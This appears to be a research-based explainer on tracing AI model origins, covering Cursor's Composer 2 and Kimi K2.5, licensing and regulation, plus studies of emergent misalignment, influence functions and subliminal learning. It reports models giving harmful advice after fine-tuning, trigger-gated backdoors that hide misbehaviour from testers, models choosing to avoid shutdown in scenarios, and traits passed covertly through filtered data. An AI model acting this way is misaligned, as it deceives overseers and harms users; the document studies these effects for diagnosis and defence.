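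Cursor then published a technical report that names Kimi K2.5, and thanked Moonshot's team in a separate post (Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*). By 6 April, Cursor had added a mention of the report to the launch post, which still did not name the base model.

### What Cursor added

Fynn's description of Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" understates Cursor's work, if the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is accurate. Cursor's researchers chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge, running costs and other measures. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token.

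Cursor first continued pretraining the base model on a large dataset, mostly code. Most of this training used passages of up to about 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended the limit to about 256,000 so that the model could work with large programs. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on specific coding tasks.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model attempted each problem several times, using the same tools it would have in the product, and the researchers updated its parameters according to the quality of the solutions. They also rewarded good coding style and penalised unnecessary length. When the model developed bad habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, they sometimes added rewards to correct them.

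Fireworks AI provided access to Kimi K2.5 and also ran the model as it generated these practice solutions, using computers in the United States and Europe. Cursor sent Fireworks the changed parameters after every training step. At least three companies therefore contributed to the model before any customer used it.

The table shows how the base model and Composer 2 scored on three coding tests.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
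|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The largest gain, 25.3 points, is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. This is unsurprising, because Cursor designed the training to resemble such sessions.

Composer 2's gain over Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual is 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi, but only 0.7 using Moonshot's. The two companies tested Kimi with different software around it, and their scores for it differ by 7.9 points. On this test, the testing set-up seems to have mattered almost as much as Cursor's extra training.

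Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. These shares do not measure how much each contributed to the model's behaviour, because a small amount of later training can change a behaviour that took far more computing power to create. The table estimates the effect of Cursor's training by comparing the model before and after it. Estimating the effect of choosing Kimi would require putting a different base model through the same training. Cursor did try its continued pretraining on a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it did so to study how that stage affects reinforcement learning, not to compare possible base models for Composer 2.

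### What the disclosure left out

Knowing the base model lets an investigator trace Composer 2 one step up the supply chain. Cursor does not list the datasets that went into Kimi K2.5, and it describes its own pretraining data only as a "code-dominated data mix". According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, Moonshot released the finished model's parameters but no training code.

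Suppose Composer 2 repeatedly suggests an insecure way to store passwords. An investigator could try the same request on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. If Kimi made the same suggestion, the fault probably came from Moonshot's training, but without records of the training data, the investigator could not find the examples responsible. The missing records also matter to other AI developers, since Anthropic has alleged that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs.

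### The attribution clause in Kimi's licence

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Anyone who uses the model "(or any derivative works thereof)" in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface of such product or service".

Passing either threshold triggers the clause. Cursor had over a million daily users, far below the first threshold. But its sales had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by February 2026, according to *Cursor Ships Composer 2*, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the second threshold. The clause requires the name to appear in the product, so a reference in a technical report would not satisfy it.

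VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have been meeting this requirement at launch. However, a copyright owner can license the same work to different customers on different terms, and Moonshot described Cursor's use as authorised. The arrangement with Fireworks may have waived the display requirement or replaced the public licence. Its terms are not public, so the omission of Kimi's name does not prove a breach. Moonshot, the company with the right to complain, did not complain in its statement.

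If a private agreement did waive the clause, it removed a requirement through which customers would have learned about Kimi. A licence protects the party that grants it, so Moonshot was free to give up its credit. Cursor's customers had no say, although they had their own reasons to want to know the model's origin.

The condition can also be lost by mistake. A hobbyist might fine-tune Kimi K2.5, rename it and upload it to Hugging Face with an MIT label. A large company that builds a product on the hobbyist's version would see no display requirement. The hobbyist could not cancel Moonshot's condition, but the company would have no obvious reason to look for it. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent but relies on uploaders to fill it in. Such losses are probably common, since few applications in the Queen's University study of permissive licences kept a model's notice.

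Moonshot has since tightened its terms. Willison (2026) explained in July that companies selling access to models need a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if they and their affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any twelve months. The older clause set the same figure for a single month. The new condition applies to hosting companies such as Fireworks, which Moonshot can identify more easily than the many products running on their servers.

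### How to test a model's ancestry

If Cursor had blocked Fynn's proxy and said nothing, outsiders would have needed evidence from the model itself. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for tracing text to a model into two groups. Some infer the source from the model's ordinary behaviour and give probabilistic results. Others look for a marker that the developer planted in advance, which gives a clearer answer if the marker is still detectable. For the second kind to work here, Moonshot would have had to plant a marker before releasing Kimi K2.5, and the marker would have had to survive all of Cursor's training.

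A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers who build on a base model usually keep its tokenizer because the model has learned to work with that set of tokens. A tester can submit unusual text, such as rare surnames or a mixture of Chinese and English, and check whether the service counts the same number of tokens as Kimi's public tokenizer.

Different token counts would be evidence against a shared ancestor, but matching counts are weaker evidence for one, because anyone can train a model from scratch with an open tokenizer. Average token size is even weaker evidence. In a footnote to its launch post, Cursor wrote that Composer's tokens are similar in size to those of OpenAI's GPT models, while Anthropic's are about 15 per cent smaller. A reader relying on this might have guessed that Composer 2 came from OpenAI.

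Anyone who holds both models can compare their parameters directly. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated parameters, even if they learned from the same text. However, a fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to its parent's.

One common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose three of the base model's parameters are (0.80, −0.30, 0.50). If the same three in a suspected descendant are (0.78, −0.28, 0.53), the similarity is 0.999. If they are (−0.10, 0.60, 0.20), it is −0.25. With only three numbers, either result could be chance, but an accidental match over billions of parameters is practically impossible.

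Someone could try to hide a model's origin by rearranging its internal units without changing its answers, so testers have to allow for that. The larger obstacle with Composer 2 is that Cursor does not publish its parameters. A regulator that obtained them might find that they closely resemble Kimi's. Cursor's researchers report that each step of reinforcement learning changed the model so little that they could compress the update to a few gigabytes. But there were many steps, and continued pretraining had already changed the parameters, so the size of one update does not show how much the finished model differs from Kimi.

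Testers who can only send requests to a model can compare its replies with those of other models. They might give 1,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated models, and record the next word each one chooses. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent 620 times and with the closest unrelated model 450 times. If its real rate of agreement with the possible parent were also 45 per cent, the count would typically vary by about 16 from one set of sentences to another, so a difference of 170 is far too large to be chance.

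Two models may give similar replies even if neither was built on the other, because they learned from the same documents or one learned from the other's outputs. Testers need to compare them with unrelated models that had similar training, but may not know which models those are. Heavy later training, like Cursor's, can also make a model less similar to its base. Outsiders can use Composer 2 only through Cursor's product, whose instructions and tools affect the replies.

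Even a fairly accurate test would wrongly flag many products if it were used to screen a whole market. If 100 out of 1,000 products contained a Kimi model, a test that detected 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would produce 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so one flag in three would be false. A regulator could reasonably treat a flag as grounds to ask a company for its records, but not as proof that the company had hidden something.

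### Whether Cursor counts as a provider in the EU

European law can require a company to name its base model, but only if the company has changed that model enough. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said it would generally treat a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

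By Robinson's estimate, the Kimi base accounted for a quarter of the total computing, so Cursor used three times as much as the base did. The threshold is one third of the base's computing, which would put Cursor at nine times the threshold.

The estimate could be badly wrong without changing the result. A company that modifies a model using one third as much computing as the original took accounts for a quarter of the combined total, so any modifier responsible for more than 25 per cent of that total is over the threshold. Kimi could have accounted for 70 per cent of Composer 2's computing, instead of 25, and Cursor would still have exceeded the threshold.

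As a provider, Cursor would have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It would also have to publish a training data summary that names Kimi K2.5. These duties cover only Cursor's own changes, and they already applied when Composer 2 came out.

Parts of this reasoning can be disputed. Robinson gave a round figure without explaining what he had counted. Cursor might also argue that a model specialised in coding is not general-purpose, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the product's ability to answer questions, write plans and search the web. The one-third rule only indicates how the Commission reads the AI Act. The Commission can revise it, and courts do not have to follow it.

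The threshold also exempts the products that have changed least from their base models. If another company lightly fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, using a tenth of the original training compute, and sold the result under its own name, its product would depend on Moonshot's work far more than Composer 2 does. Yet the company would not count as a provider and would not have to publish a summary naming Kimi. The threshold makes sense for deciding who should document new training, but less sense for deciding who should tell customers where a model came from.

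### The House committees' investigation

In the United States, the case became part of a dispute over national security. In April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, starting with Anysphere and Airbnb. They added DoorDash in July and published their findings on 20 November.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that models are harder to trace than the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress earlier paid to remove from American networks. In their report's foreword, they warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they cite Composer 2 as an example and point out that its origin became public only because an independent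 developer identified it.

A search of contracts and invoices would have missed the other two companies' use of Chinese models, because neither had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Cursor's use did involve a commercial arrangement, but the public did not know about it.

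The chairmen also write that each product made from such a model carries the original's "training and behavior". Composer 2 does carry the original's training, in the sense that Cursor built on the parameters Moonshot had trained, but the claim about behavior is too sweeping because Cursor's own training changed how the model performs and behaves. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That is a good reason to test Composer 2 for the same fault, but its use of a Chinese base model does not by itself show that the fault is present.

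Running a downloaded model does not in itself send customers' code to the developer in China, and the computers described in Cursor's report are in the United States and Europe. The remaining concern is what the model learned before Cursor obtained it, which neither company has documented in detail.

The committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban would be difficult to apply without the list, since an agency would have to rely on its suppliers' word or on the tests described above. For Composer 2, the list could name Kimi K2.5 and its version, but it would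 reveal Moonshot's training data only if Moonshot supplied the information.

A ban could also discourage honest answers, because a supplier that expects to lose a contract if it names a Chinese base model has a stronger motive to leave it out. The government would therefore need a way to check the lists and penalize false ones.

Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It has set no timetable and has not decided whether to go ahead (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Neither Cursor nor SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August, responded to CNBC's request for comment.

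## Emergent misalignment: tracing broad misbehaviour to fine-tuning data

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further to improve its coding and measured the improvement with coding tests. Further training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that are not in the new data. In February 2025, Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour, other than simple error, that conflicts with what the developer or user intended.

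### The insecure code experiment

In each of the dataset's 6,000 examples, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without warning the user. The researchers fine-tuned several models on it, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

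The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user complained about their husband, the fine-tuned model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

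Two controls helped to isolate the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training data asked for it for teaching purposes. The insecure code therefore led to misalignment only when the user had not asked for it. A provenance record that covered only the code, its origin and its licence would be identical for both insecure-code datasets, although only one of them caused misalignment.

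Dataset size and the choice of model also mattered. Training on 500 different examples had little effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless asked to reply in code. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular trigger. The model then behaved normally unless the trigger appeared, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

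### Other data with the same effect

Researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment, around 40 per cent, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though for code the share had to reach three quarters.

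These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Most studies use a few dozen questions at most and have another AI model grade the answers. For the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences. They measured misalignment rates of 5.88 per cent for unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.52 per cent for scatological ones, about the same as another group had found for insecure code. Either harmless but odd data can cause misalignment, or the test partly measures something other than misalignment.

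*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

Misalignment rates of 20 per cent or more are harder to dismiss, particularly when training on a matching dataset of good advice produces almost no misaligned answers. A group at the University of Bonn made this comparison with medical, legal and security advice (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Four open-weight models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time after training on bad advice, and less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice.

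### What the base model contributes

None of the six thousand coding examples used for fine-tuning mentions Hitler, so whatever a fine-tuned model says about him must draw on something it learned earlier. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

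One proposed explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model then also shows that character's other behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the four open-weight models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of them produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most, and found many stories about villains and domination, often on blogs and fan sites. This is only a correlation, and because the models' pretraining data is secret, the researchers had to search a public substitute. They could therefore identify a kind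 of text but not the documents responsible.

Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI model produced from the same material raised the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B to as much as 10.4 per cent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave a rate of about 4 per cent in the same model, so both the subject matter and the format seem to affect the rate.

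In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that emergent misalignment comes from the model adopting an evil character. They took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the base model's activations. Questions closer to the data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also cut misalignment rates by about half on average.

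The two accounts disagree about what the base model contains, but in both, the fine-tuning data triggers a disposition that the base model must supply. GPT-4o would not have recommended antifreeze without the bad data, and GPT-4o mini probably would not have done so even with it. Removing either contribution removes the effect, as with C's fine-tuning and D's prompt in the medicines example, so experiments cannot divide the blame between the company that chose the data and the company that made the model.

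### Pretraining text about AI

The base model's disposition may come partly from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

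| Pretraining data | Scenarios like those in the added text | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse. The falls in the second and fourth rows are much larger and also appear in scenarios that the added text did not cover.

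Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the version pretrained on ordinary text. The version with extra text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary version, so an auditor who finds such text in a pretraining dataset cannot assume it made the finished model worse.

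The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not fine-tune them on insecure code or bad advice. This experiment supports the general claim that pretraining text shapes a model's later behaviour, but it does not show that text about AI caused the answers in Betley's experiment.

### How influence functions work

Suppose company C finds that its fine-tuned model is misaligned and wants to know which of its 6,000 training conversations caused the problem. It could remove one conversation, train again and compare the results, but testing every conversation this way would take 6,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the results without retraining. They calculate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or slightly less.

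Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible, where loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. At that point the examples are in balance: some would pull a parameter up, others would pull it down, and the pulls cancel out. Giving one example a little extra weight upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until it is restored. They shift a long way if the loss is nearly flat around the minimum and only slightly if it curves steeply. Multiplying the shift by the behaviour's sensitivity to the parameters gives the influence:

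influence of z = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The training example |
| θ̂ | The trained model's parameters |
| φ | A number measuring the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer |
| ∇φ(θ̂) | The gradient of φ: how fast it changes as each parameter changes |
| ᵀ | Transpose: turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives one number |
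| L(z, θ̂) | The model's loss on example z |
| ∇L(z, θ̂) | The gradient of that loss |
| H | The Hessian: a square table showing how the average training loss curves as the parameters change |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian, which converts a pull on the parameters into a shift |

A positive result means that extra weight on the example increases the behaviour. The estimated effect of removing one of n examples is its influence divided by n, with the sign reversed.

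In a toy example, a model with one parameter, θ, recommends θ painkiller tablets for each day of pain. It is trained on three examples. Two recommend one tablet for one day, and the third, which is bad advice, recommends five tablets for two days. The loss for an example with x days and y tablets is ½(θx − y)². The average loss is smallest at θ̂ = 2, so the trained model recommends six tablets for three days of pain.

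The behaviour φ is that recommendation, 3θ, so its gradient is 3. The Hessian is the average of x², which is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2, and its inverse is ½. The gradient of the loss is x(θx − y), which is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for the bad example and 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 for each good one.

- Influence of the bad example: −3 × ½ × (−2) = 3
- Influence of each good example: −3 × ½ × 1 = −1.5

The bad example pushes the recommendation up and the good ones push it down. The formula predicts that removing a good example will raise the recommendation from 6 tablets to 6.5, and retraining without it gives 6.6. It predicts that removing the bad example will lower the recommendation from 6 tablets to 5, but retraining gives 3. The formula gets the direction right but badly underestimates the effect of removing the bad example, because it describes tiny changes in weight and that example is a third of the data.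 Removing one conversation in 6,000 is a much smaller change, but removing a thousand together is a large one, so researchers check their estimates by retraining.

For a large model, the Hessian is the main obstacle. With seven billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers commonly use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and represents its part of the Hessian with much smaller tables. They can also fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, or leave out the Hessian and compare the two gradients by cosine similarity. The theory has a further weakness, because it assumes that training reached a single lowest point, which is not generally true of language models. (Other methods score a whole training stage instead of single examples.)

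### Finding the bad half of a dataset

An ordinary influence function estimates which training examples made a particular answer more likely, and it often picks out examples that merely share the answer's wording. Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy, and estimates which examples strengthen that trait.

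The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets: slanted opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were good. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest or lowest ranked, retrained the model and had another AI model score its answers for the trait.

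Removing the most influential examples made the models substantially less evil. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make them more evil than training on the full dataset. On insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on only the most influential examples. Concept Influence generally performed better than ordinary influence functions.

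A much faster method did nearly as well as Concept Influence in many cases. It measures how strongly each example activates the trait's direction, without using gradients or the Hessian. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs the Hessian calculated beforehand. However, the faster method sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, where the mistakes look nothing like evil behaviour.

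The researchers also tried real data from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Training a base model on the whole collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5 per cent rated safest by the method that needs less compute gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

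Half the examples in each test dataset were good, so a method could do well just by separating good examples from bad, which an ordinary content filter might also do. C's question would be harder to answer if all its conversations were bad.

### Which bad advice does the most damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested that harder case. The study shares two authors with Concept Influence, so it is not fully independent. The group, at the research organisation EleutherAI, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 5,900 examples from each of OpenAI's datasets of wrong advice on cars, careers and education. They asked each model each of 44 questions ten times. For every change to the data, they trained 12 models with different random settings to separate real effects from chance.

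After fine-tuning on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. The table shows the rate after the researchers removed a fifth of the examples.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that a harmfulness filter rated worst | no significant change |
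| The fifth that the filter rated least harmful | about 47% |

The estimates therefore help identify which examples matter, and do so better than the WildGuard filter. But a model trained without the worst fifth of the examples still gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. Training on just 5 per cent of the examples produced misaligned answers 20 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on which ones the researchers chose. C could use such scores to improve its dataset, but not to show that only a few conversations were harmful.

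The examples that mattered most also varied between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. On the advice about cars, most models' rankings of the examples correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6, and on careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the variation between models. Scores from one model still helped to filter data for another, but they usually worked less well than the second model's own scores. A data seller therefore could not attach one danger score to each example and expect it to hold for every buyer's model.

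The researchers could not explain what the influential examples had in common. One of the most influential advised a digital strategist to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Influential advice was moderately more likely to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. Part of the difference in misalignment may come from how well a model learns the narrow task. When the researchers trained only on the least influential fifth, the model also gave bad career advice less often.

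### What each company could have known or tested

Before February 2025, C could hardly have foreseen that training its model on bad advice about medicines might make it recommend poison to an unhappy spouse. When Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers in advance how surprising various possible results would be, the researchers rated the actual ones as highly surprising. The findings are now well known, so a company that fine-tunes a model without checking for this kind of misbehaviour has a weaker excuse.

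The check needs few questions. If each answer to an unrelated question had a 5.9 per cent chance of being misaligned, 50 answers would include at least one misaligned answer about 95 per cent of the time. But C would have to ask about boredom, marriage and politics, and a company that sells answers about medicines might test only its answers on that subject. The check would also miss misbehaviour that depends on a hidden trigger.

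If C found the problem, it might be able to repair the model quickly. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) advises caution because it found similarly fast repairs and traced them largely to differences in response length. C would need to test the repaired model again.

Company B, which made the base model, chose the pretraining data and can examine the model's activations. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still passed every test question. B could also fine-tune its own model on known bad datasets before release and tell customers the results. But B could not predict the effect of C's conversations without seeing them. C could run the activation tests itself only if it had B's parameters, as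 it would with an open-weight model.

A company that hosts fine-tuning for its customers can see both the data and the model. OpenAI checks each finished model in 13 categories of harm, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers fail (OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*). None of the categories covers insecure code or a wish to rule over people, though some emergent misbehaviour would fall under violence or illegal advice. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests. Microsoft describes a similar check on its Azure service and also screens the training data, stopping the job if it finds content that is too harmful.

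Screening the data would not catch everything. Safety classifiers had already removed the answers they flagged as dangerous from the advice that Vetter and colleagues used, but the remaining answers still made all four models misaligned. Testing the finished model is the stronger safeguard, but fewer companies may now get such a test from a host. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers has no host, and nobody else has to test the result before customers use it.

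## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through data that looks harmless

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when a reader could not spot the trait in the data. They fine-tuned a model on number sequences from another model that favoured owls, and the fine-tuned model then began to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. In the emergent misalignment experiments, by contrast, a careful reader could have spotted the insecure code or the bad advice in the fine-tuning data.

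Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely use it to make smaller or cheaper versions of their own models.

### How a preference passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a trait by fine-tuning it or using a system prompt. The teacher then produced material unrelated to the trait, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned the student on the rest. As a control, they trained another student on material from a model without the trait. They asked both students neutral questions, such as which animal they liked best.

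In another version, the teacher was misaligned. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that she suspected the filter had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not tell the two kinds of numbers apart better than chance.

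Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments because the OpenAI fine-tuning service used for them is no longer available. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used models that anyone can download. They told each teacher in a system prompt that it loved a particular animal, collected 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and kept 10,000 that contained only properly formatted numbers. The effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for animals such as the eagle, panda and phoenix.

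The largest changes came when the experiment used politicians instead of animals. A Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its replies, while one trained on numbers from a teacher with a Trump prompt named him in about 78 per cent. These students also refused less often to name a favourite politician, so the numbers changed more than that one preference.

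Van der Weijden and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a reviewer using the same tool on the same data would have found almost nothing.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It concerns two identical copies of a model. One, the teacher, is adjusted very slightly to strengthen a trait. The other, the student, is then trained, also very slightly, to imitate the teacher's outputs on an unrelated task. Under suitable conditions, the student's parameters move in a direction aligned with the teacher's change, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

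A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. Its number output is a + b, and its owl score is a. Both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to raise its owl score moves a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. The student is then trained only to match that number output. Because a and b affect the output equally, training raises each of them to 0.05. The student's owl score therefore rises from 0 to 0.05 without any training on owls.

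Now suppose the student has a different base model, in which the number output is still a + b but the owl score is a − b. The same training again raises both parameters to 0.05. The student learns the number, but its owl score stays at 0 because the two increases cancel out.

The theorem covers a very small training step and gives only its direction. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the student usually trains only on numbers sampled from the teacher, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how much of a trait will transfer.

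Tang and colleagues measured how similar the teacher and student models must be for a trait to transfer. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their initial random parameters or in the order of their training data. In the table, a run counts as transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
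|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the bottom row shows far more successful runs than chance would produce. A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but transfer without one was much weaker and less frequent. The last column overstates the results in the lower rows because it leaves out the runs without transfer. Many of the best results between different Pythia models also came after long training that had begun to damage the student's general language ability.

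A shared base model mattered less when the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Using this form of distillation, Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A company that has only a rival's written replies cannot train this way, because text alone does not contain those probabilities.

### Rival explanations

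In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's activations, and found that training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed that shift from the teacher's activations as it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had the prompt.

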